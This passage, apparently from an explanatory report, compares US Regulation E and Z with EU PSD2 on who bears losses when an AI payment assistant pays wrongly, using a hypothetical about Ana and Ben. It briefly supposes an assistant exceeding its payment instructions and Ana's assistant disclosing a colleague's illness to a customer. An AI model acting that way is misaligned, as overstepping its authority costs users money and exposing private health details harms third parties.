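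| What happened | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | EU payment under PSD2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief uses stolen payment details | The consumer loses at most $50 after a prompt report, and possibly much more after a late one | The consumer loses at most $50 | The bank refunds the payment; the consumer may bear up to €50, or more after fraud or gross negligence |
| An assistant with permission to pay exceeds its instructions | Unsettled, but the consumer may bear the whole loss | Unsettled | Unsettled |
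| The consumer approves a payment because of a false invoice | Usually the consumer's loss | Usually authorised, but the consumer can dispute goods that never arrive | Usually the consumer's loss |

Regulation E is the relevant federal rule for US debit cards and bank transfers. Under its official commentary, a consumer who gives somebody, such as a relative or co-worker, the means and authority to make payments is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. It is unclear whether a software agent, or the company behind it, counts as such a person. If it does, connecting an assistant to a bank account carries a serious risk.

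Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50. But use of a card isn't unauthorised if the person using it had "apparent authority", and a shop could argue that an assistant holding Ana's card had it. She would also have the right to dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that weren't delivered as agreed. This may help when an assistant buys the wrong thing, though a shop that delivered exactly what the assistant ordered would have a good defence.

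Under PSD2, a payment is authorised if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank. The bank's record that someone used a card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. A signed mandate would be stronger evidence. It could help Ana if the assistant exceeded its limits, but could hurt her if the assistant stayed within limits she hadn't understood. If she approves a transfer to the thief's account, her bank has normally done its job by following the account number, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. It may owe her a refund if it didn't do the name check. She would normally still owe Ben the €480.

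These protections are mainly for consumers. Ana's company account may come under less generous rules or the terms of its contract with the bank.

At the banking conference that PYMNTS covered in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers a strong reason to prevent such mistakes, but it is one official's view, not a rule. In September, US lawmakers had discussed who is responsible for agents' payments without settling the question, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). AP2 doesn't assign liability either. Its mandates supply evidence, and the payment networks use it to decide who is liable.

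The EU is replacing PSD2 with a package that aims to reduce fraud and adapt the rules to new technology, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none. Berryman (2026) explained a few days later, in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, that Parliament still had to vote, so the new rules were not yet law.

None of these payment rules covers Ben's colleague, whose illness Ana's assistant revealed to a customer. The colleague might have a claim under data protection or privacy law, but would first have to find out about the email.
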